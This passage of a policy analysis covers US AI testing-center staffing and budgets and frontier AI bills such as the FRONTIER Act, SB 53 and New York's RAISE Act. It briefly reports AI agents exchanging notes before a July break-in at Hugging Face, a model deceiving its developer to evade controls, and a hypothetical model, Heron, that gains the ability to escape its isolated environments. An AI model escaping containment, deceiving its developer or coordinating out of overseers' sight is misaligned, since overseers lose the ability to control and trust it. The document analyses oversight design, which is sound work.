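The administration could raise the center's budget without waiting for Congress. According to IFP, NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over about 70% of a $1.1 billion research account. Raising the budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible money, so the center's small budget is partly a choice by the department that runs it. The increase would come from other NIST laboratories, some of which do valuable work.

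### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

A bigger budget helps only if the center can fill its posts. The America First Policy Institute puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000. In 2025, an ordinary federal employee could earn at most $250,600, including bonuses, without special permission. New officials may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. The 15 experts under H.R. 9363 would earn more than other civil servants, but still less than 60% of that industry median.

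The think tank's brief recommends giving the center preferential access to fellows from the US Tech Force, a federal program for 1,000 technical fellows on one- to two-year terms. The program drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. The brief also suggests letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal hiring rules, as the Pentagon already does with some specialists.

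The brief also suggests a reserve of technologists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. It proposes trying this at the Pentagon, where it might work. The arrangement would suit a testing center badly, because few developers would show an unreleased model to someone who will return to a competitor.

Britain's institute, UK AISI, also pays less than industry, yet it has recruited more than 100 technical staff. It says it can offer them early access to several companies' models and priority use of a public computing program worth more than £1.5 billion. Pay may therefore matter less than working conditions. Collin Burns lost the top job at the American center within days, reportedly because of his past work at Anthropic. The next candidate from a leading developer may still fear the same outcome, even if the job paid $95,000 more.

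### How many testers would it take?

The number of testers depends on how many models a rule covers (*R* per year), how many people test each one (*n*), for how many months (*m*), and what share of their working time they spend on tests (*u*):

testers = *R* × *n* × *m* ÷ (12 × *u*).

Suppose a rule covers 30 releases a year and eight people spend a month testing each one. The center would then need 20 people working only on testing. At $400,000 per person, a little above IFP's figure to allow for senior pay, they would cost $8 million. The whole $10 million would pay for 25 people and no computing, which leaves five people to design new tests, write standards, follow Chinese developers and run the office.

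All these inputs are invented, so the table varies them.

| Change to the assumptions | Testers | Cost of testers |
|---|---|---|
| Only 10 releases covered | 7 | $3 million |
| None | 20 | $8 million |
| Staff spend 70% of their time on tests | 29 | $11 million |
| Major updates count, making 60 releases | 40 | $16 million |
| Two extra tests of each model during internal use | 60 | $24 million |
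| Fifteen people test each model for two months | 75 | $30 million |
| Sixty releases, 15 people, two months, 70% of time | 214 | $86 million |

Obernolte was right that nobody can name the correct sum, at least until Congress decides which models to cover and how thoroughly to test them. A narrow rule with a good test may need fewer people than the center employs now. If the rule covers updates and internal use, where some of the worst incidents of 2026 began, the cost of testers alone could use up IFP's whole budget.

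Computing is an additional cost. Renting 250 H100s for a month at $2 an hour each costs about $365,000, so 30 tests on that scale would cost $11 million, more than the center's allocation. A developer may let the center use its closed model for free, but the developer then decides how much testing it is willing to pay for.

The testing staff also needs spare capacity, because releases come at uneven intervals. With 30 one-month tests a year, an average of 2.5 are under way at any time. If releases came at random, three or more tests would overlap about 46% of the time, and 20 testers can run only two at once. Forty testers could run five at once and would fall short only about 4% of the time. Real releases probably cluster more than random ones would, since developers time them to answer rivals.

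### Britain has the staff but not the powers

The British institute gets £66 million a year, or about $89 million. By March 2026 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major developers, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. In October the government announced another £120 million for the institute (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

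The American center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, with perhaps a quarter of the technical staff. This does not show that it is more efficient, because one evaluation can take a few days' work or a few months', and neither country publishes enough to compare their evaluations.

IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing AI models as Britain does. This overstates the need, because testing a model costs about the same in both countries even though the US budget is larger.

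The British institute is well funded but cannot compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it relies on the goodwill of frontier developers and that its approach has come under threat. The US government has more leverage even without a new law, because the leading developers are American, want federal contracts and have seen what an export order can do. But companies that cooperate out of fear may share as little as they can.

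### What other American regulators can do

Regulators of older technologies can demand what the AI center has to request. ABC News points out that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, crashes cars, publishes the results and sets national standards.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has both resources and power. In 2024 it had nearly 3,000 staff and a budget of roughly $1 billion, about 100 times the AI center's. The companies it regulates pay for most of that budget through mandatory fees. Its resident inspectors work at every operating nuclear power plant and have a right to go where they need to.

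IFP's proposal to place government staff inside frontier developers would be the nearest equivalent. The staff could learn about research projects and internal deployments that have no release date. But they would not catch everything, and would probably have missed the notes between agents that preceded OpenAI's July break-in.

The nuclear commission's thoroughness can also make it slow. It took about six years to certify NuScale's small reactor design, from an application at the end of 2016 to a final rule in January 2023. A reactor design may stay in use for decades, but a frontier model that waited even one year for approval would be obsolete by the time it went on sale.

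The FAA saves time and staff by letting manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. This went badly wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control software. A government that relies on AI developers' own tests needs enough specialists to notice what a company has left out.

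### Duties without staff

Making tests mandatory would not solve a shortage of testers. Suppose Congress requires a test for each of those 30 releases, but the center has only 12 testers, who can finish 18 tests a year. If every model has to wait its turn, 12 models will be in the queue after a year, and the next one to arrive will wait eight months. Open models trail closed ones by perhaps three to six months, so the public could download a similar open model, without safeguards, while the closed one was still waiting to be tested.

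Congress could instead let a developer release its model after 30 days even if the test isn't finished. Then either 12 of the 30 models would get no test, or all 30 would get a less thorough one. Developers would also learn to submit models when the center was busiest.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would create a similar problem. It gives most of its work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post that the bill creates only through one line in its definitions. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, rules for licensing private assessors, and confidential procedures for reporting incidents. The formal reviews and waiting periods for a major federal rule can alone take 300 days.

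The bill authorizes no money for the office, gives it no special hiring authority and lets it charge only limited fees. The bill does not mention the testing center. The June draft of the Great American AI Act gave similar duties to the center's director, with $100 million a year for three years and the right to pay experts above the usual scale.

Unlike the department's other under secretaries, the new one would not need Senate confirmation. Skipping confirmation would fill the post sooner, but senators have good reason to question the candidate first. The official would advise the Commerce secretary on emergency orders to suspend a model, even one that a company uses only internally.

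Bills often change a great deal after introduction, and Obernolte sponsors both this one and H.R. 9363. He could combine the staff from one with the powers from the other. He would then have to rewrite the ban on using companies' information to regulate them, or the under secretary might be unable to act on much of the center's information.

Some of the bill's duties would cost little and help a small office. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send Commerce regular summaries of the risks from internal use. State law leaves a gap, since IFP concludes that neither California's nor New York's act would have required OpenAI to disclose the July break-in. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would go further by covering internal models with a demonstrated ability to greatly speed up AI research. A few people can read such reports but would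 need help checking them.

### Would a larger agency be captured, leak or become a weapon?

An agency is "captured" when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. ABC News reported that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. A company can want competent testers for honest reasons, but passing a government test also gives it a seal of approval, which large developers can get most easily. The America First Policy Institute wants the center to be industry's "front door" for requests such as deregulation. Staff who help a company with those requests may find it awkward to fail its model.

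Money from companies is a more direct risk. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a foundation to let industry and charities fund some of the center's activities. In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The government is putting in £100 million. Mandatory fees, like those nuclear plants pay, are safer because no company can threaten to withdraw them.

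Keeping the center small would not protect it from capture, because a tester without its own computers or experts has to rely on the developer to explain the model, and the developer can easily slant the explanation.

The Federation of American Scientists worries that EO 14409 concentrates power in the NSA's director, who both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The federation proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. The centers' agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money, and they already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Since the Pentagon sponsors several of these centers, they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

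More staff could also mean more leaks, though the danger depends more on what each employee can access than on how many there are. For most tests, officials need only API access, so a leak would expose test results but not the model itself. Those results could still help attackers.

Classified tests are harder to arrange this way, and the government has few secure machines to run them on. In 2025 US Central Command acquired 28 H100 chips for classified work. The America First Policy Institute notes that the command's chief data officer knew of no comparable capacity on the Defense Department's classified networks. Those chips have 2.24 terabytes of memory in total, too little to hold the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at one byte per parameter. The institute proposes 100,000 chips for all the government's classified AI work, and testing would need only a small fraction of them.

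People on both sides of the debate over regulation worry about political misuse. IFP wants a much larger center but warns against creating a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse. A president could order tests of a critic's models but not an ally's. Judge Lin's finding that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech makes that fear hard to dismiss.

But officials withdrew Fable 5 and delayed GPT-5.6 when the center was tiny, so its small size did not stop them. A better-staffed center could at least produce evidence that a court or congressional committee could use to check such decisions. Letting the same officials test and suspend models would increase the risk much more than adding staff would, which is a good reason to keep those jobs apart.

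IFP considers the center's autonomy more important than its size. It also wants the center to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, which resembles the arrangement that alarmed critics in November. The center could have both if the White House receives its findings but cannot suppress them. H.R. 9363 lets the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council, but it does not prevent suppression. Publication is at the director's discretion, and the Commerce secretary appoints the director without a fixed term, so a secretary who disliked a report could replace the director.

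Congress could protect the director from dismissal, but that protection has limits. By law, a president may remove a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a commissioner, who said Trump had given no cause. Congress could also require every test result to be sent to the relevant committees within a month, in classified form where necessary. That requirement would still apply if the director were dismissed.

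## Can rules be written that keep up with the industry?

A well-staffed testing center can still enforce an outdated rule. Under several designs meant to prevent this, Congress or a state sets a general duty and someone who can move faster fills in the technical details.

### Disclosure and incident reports

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they judge catastrophic risks, reduce them and protect model weights. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Developers must review the framework every year and explain any major change within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model they release. The law doesn't specify any tests that a model must pass, but the attorney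 general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

Developers can therefore change their tests as their models improve, without waiting for legislators. Outsiders can also check whether a company keeps its written promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework promised for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI disputed this, saying the promise covered only models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The group could not have made its argument without a published framework. But companies that write their own promises can loosen them in the next version, and they have a reason to do so if the law punishes them for breaking those promises.

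The public has learned very little from the incident reports, because SB 53 exempts them from public records requests and the state's first anonymized summary isn't due until 2027. Most of what outsiders know about the incidents of 2026 comes from the companies' announcements and from investigators they invited.

SB 53's definition of an incident is also narrow. A stolen model or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

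New York's amended RAISE Act follows the same pattern but requires incident reports within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no company has had to file anything under it yet. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Disclosure does little to restrain a company that openly describes a weak safety plan. Defenders of disclosure can reply that governments need information before they can write stricter rules, and that reports cost developers little. Those are good reasons to start with disclosure, though they would be stronger if officials published more of what they learned.

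### From a company's framework to a private assessor

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) borrows much of SB 53 and adds private assessors. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this approach. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, he argues that lawmakers will fail if they try to write perfect rules and freeze them in place. He wants competing verifiers to do the technical work.

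Suppose Heron's developer is large enough for the act's top tier. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, oversight would work like this:

1. The developer publishes a safety framework that meets minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department. It must explain how the company decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally.
2. Every year, an outside auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result.
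3. An independent verification organization, a private body licensed by Commerce, judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. It can see unredacted records and question staff.
4. The assessor reports to Commerce and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the assessor then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
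5. If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model.

To get a license, an assessor must explain how its tests will keep pace with changes in the industry. Commerce must revoke the license if new technology makes the assessor's methods obsolete. Congress therefore doesn't have to name a benchmark that models may outgrow in a year. But Commerce needs staff with the expertise to notice when a method is obsolete.

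The standard that assessors apply is also vague. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks, and nobody can reliably calculate either. Suppose Heron would bring $500 million in benefits a year and could cause a $100 billion disaster. Two assessors might both test Heron competently and still disagree about the yearly chance of disaster. One who puts it at 1 in 10,000 would expect a yearly loss of $10 million and approve the safeguards, while one who puts it at 1 in 100 would expect a loss of $1 billion and reject them.

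The act would give Commerce 180 days to write three sets of rules, covering frameworks, licenses, and which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Commerce would probably miss the deadline because it would have to take public comments on all three.

Even if Commerce met the deadline, assessments would start late. A developer has a year to hire an assessor after Commerce licenses the first available one, and the assessor's first report could take six more months. If licensing took three months, the first report might arrive 27 months after the act became law. On METR's middle trend, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow roughly 75-fold in that time. The assessor could still choose up-to-date tests in month 27, so the rule would not be outdated by then.

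The White House may get assessors into companies sooner. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trump's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor?

People often cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing's own employees helped certify, as a warning about delegated oversight. Late in development, Boeing let the plane's flight-control software act at lower speeds but did not tell the officials who decided what pilots had to learn. The FRONTIER Act would avoid part of this problem by using outside firms and requiring new assessments when risks change significantly. But its assessors would still depend on developers to tell them about some changes.

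Credit rating agencies are a closer comparison, because they are separate companies chosen and paid by the firms they judge. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. An agency that gave honest but low ratings risked losing business to a competitor.

The same pressure could be worse in AI, since perhaps fewer than ten companies would be large enough to need an assessor. Losing one as a client could cost an assessor much of its income. The bill requires assessors to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry, but it also has developers hire them.

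An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited polluted less.

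Particulates are much easier to measure than catastrophic risk, but the incentive problem is the same. The FRONTIER Act already lets Commerce order extra assessments to check an assessor's findings. Congress could also have Commerce assign assessors at random and pay them from fees on developers.

The bill also shields licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence that an assessor's willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. This protection has a practical case, because few firms would assess a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the main risk for a merely careless assessor would be losing its license. Congress could instead cap damages, which would leave some financial penalty for carelessness.

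### Emergency orders

The act would give Commerce a clearer power than the export statute it used against Anthropic in June. The secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Normally, the developer would first get a chance to fix the problem. The order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which Commerce would have to justify it. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new written finding. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days.

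These rules would have given Anthropic more protection, since the company says officials gave it only verbal evidence. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. A model could again be offline for 19 days, as Fable 5 was, without a judge considering whether the evidence justified it.

The word "imminent" also limits the secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a sufficiently large disaster. Read literally, the bill would let the secretary act on a present risk of a disaster that might be years away.

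The bill makes these orders the government's only way to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not rule out another export order. Lutnick's stated concern in June was that foreign military intelligence might get hold of the models, and Commerce could argue that this is a separate concern from imminent catastrophic risk.

An emergency order would also cover new versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates, their successors and people who knowingly acted with them, so it would not stop a foreign rival that had distilled Heron on its own.

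### The November revisions and their rivals

The July bill had a serious timing problem because it would have displaced state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports as soon as it took effect, while some federal duties would not begin for at least a year. AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

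Trahan released a summary of a revised version of the bill on November 19, Targeted News Service reported. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version no longer preempts stronger state laws, which solves this problem. It would still create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but it is the least prescriptive of three frontier AI bills under discussion.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day as Trahan's summary. It calls for safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. Maloy,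 a Utah Republican, also wanted to leave room for her state's own safeguards, so at least one Republican supports new federal duties without preemption. The sponsors released draft text on December 2, Targeted News Service reported.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Published criteria would make this fairer than the informal approvals of 2026. But a licensing office might need a new method for each new danger, and models would have to wait while the office developed it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could release a model while an assessor was still reviewing it, so a slow review would delay safety fixes rather than the release.

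### Staged permission

Regulators can also give an AI system more freedom as evidence about it accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

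Utah didn't have to predict how well the AI would prescribe. If it often makes mistakes, a doctor should discover this before any of the first 100 patients receives a bad prescription. Rare mistakes are harder to find. If each patient has a chance *e* of getting a seriously wrong prescription, the chance of seeing no such mistake among *n* patients is

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

If an AI made errors with 3% of patients, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 100, so a clean record at that point would be fairly good evidence that the rate was below 3%. A clean record after 500 patients would be equally good evidence of a rate below 0.6%. But if the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that doctors saw none in the first 500.

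That may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be much less reassuring for a frontier model that could help someone attack a power grid, because one failure might be a catastrophe. A frontier model also has no short list of permitted actions, and its developer may change it every few weeks. If Nolla replaced its AI after patient 500, the new one would start under the lightest supervision unless the rules required it to return to an earlier stage.

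Regulators could adapt the idea by limiting what a frontier model can access. Heron might start in an isolated test environment, then work on ordinary company files, and get internet access or permission to act unsupervised only after passing further tests. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 was a crude version of this, but nobody outside the process knew the requirements for moving to the next stage, which a written rule could make public.

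### Powers kept in reserve

*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, recommends that governments prepare to regulate before deciding how much regulation they need. Officials would build expertise, collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers and practice testing models. Agencies would also have definitions they could update faster than Congress can amend a statute. Winter and Bullock expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost and companies very little.

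Under this approach, an agency that already receives reports and knows how to test models can learn during the delay and act sooner if it finds a serious danger.

People who distrust government may object that officials will eventually use any power they have, whether or not the evidence justifies it. That fear is reasonable, since in June 2026 Commerce used a 2018 export statute in a way that Congress had probably not imagined. But the episode also shows that officials who lack a suitable power won't necessarily hold back. A narrower power with published criteria and a right to a hearing could be safer than leaving them to stretch an old statute.

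Expiry dates can limit such powers if renewal is difficult. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have been renewing the emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 45 years. The FRONTIER Act also lets the secretary renew orders indefinitely, but only with new findings that a court could review. Congress could go further by requiring its own approval after, say, two renewals.

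Expiry dates suit emergency orders better than they suit basic oversight systems. Companies have already lost legal protection for sharing reports of software flaws because Congress let a useful law lapse. If an incident reporting system expired the same way, officials would stop receiving information on an arbitrary date.

Scheduled revisions avoid that problem but are easy to postpone. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years, but the agency has often missed the deadline and acted only after someone sued. The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires a yearly review of the rules for safety frameworks, but nothing happens automatically if Commerce skips it. One possible fix is to let assessors use a newer published standard when an official review is more than six months late.

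### A new ability during internal use

Suppose Heron's developer starts using the model internally in February and has no plans to release it. After more post-training, Heron gains the ability to break out of the isolated environments it runs in. An engineer notices on March 17. Heron hasn't harmed anyone, and its new ability isn't yet an incident under SB 53.

The table assumes that each design is already in force. Resident examiners come from *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, discussed below.

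| Design | How officials would find out | How soon after March 17 | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summary of internal risks | Up to about three months | California could fine the company for breaking the law, but not suspend Heron |
| FRONTIER Act, company reports | Summary of internal risks, or an incident report if the company lost control of Heron | Up to about three months, or 72 hours after the company learned of the incident | Commerce secretary |
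| FRONTIER Act, assessor | Special report or emergency referral | Three to seven days after the assessor reached its conclusion | Commerce secretary |
| Staged permission, if it covered internal use | Test before Heron got more access | At the next stage | Whoever granted permission |
| Reserve powers | Whistleblower or request for information | Possibly days | An agency, if Congress had already given it the power |
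| Resident examiners | Direct observation | Possibly the same day | Depends on the examiners' powers |

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes stationing independent examiners inside developers, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. They would use a common scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards at each level. Examiners would probably hear about Heron sooner than an assessor who visited occasionally. They could still miss it, because a large developer may have thousands of agents running at once.

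Most of these designs depend on someone noticing the new ability. At OpenAI, a 72-hour deadline would have made no difference until someone read and understood the notes that agents were leaving for one another before the July break-in. Such deadlines can also discourage a company from looking for problems, since the clock starts only when the company learns of one. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring developers to test internal models at set intervals and after major changes.

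Staged permission could help even while Heron's new ability went unnoticed, because Heron would do less damage without an internet connection or access to other models' weights. This isolation would make internal research slower and more expensive, and it would have to work better than OpenAI's did in July.

The engineer may be the government's fastest source. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that it gives whistleblowers no route for reporting violations. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the July bill dropped the June draft's strong protections for employees across the industry. SB 53 would protect the engineer from retaliation if managing safety risks was part of her job. If she was an ordinary programmer who happened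 to see what Heron could do, she might risk her job by reporting it.
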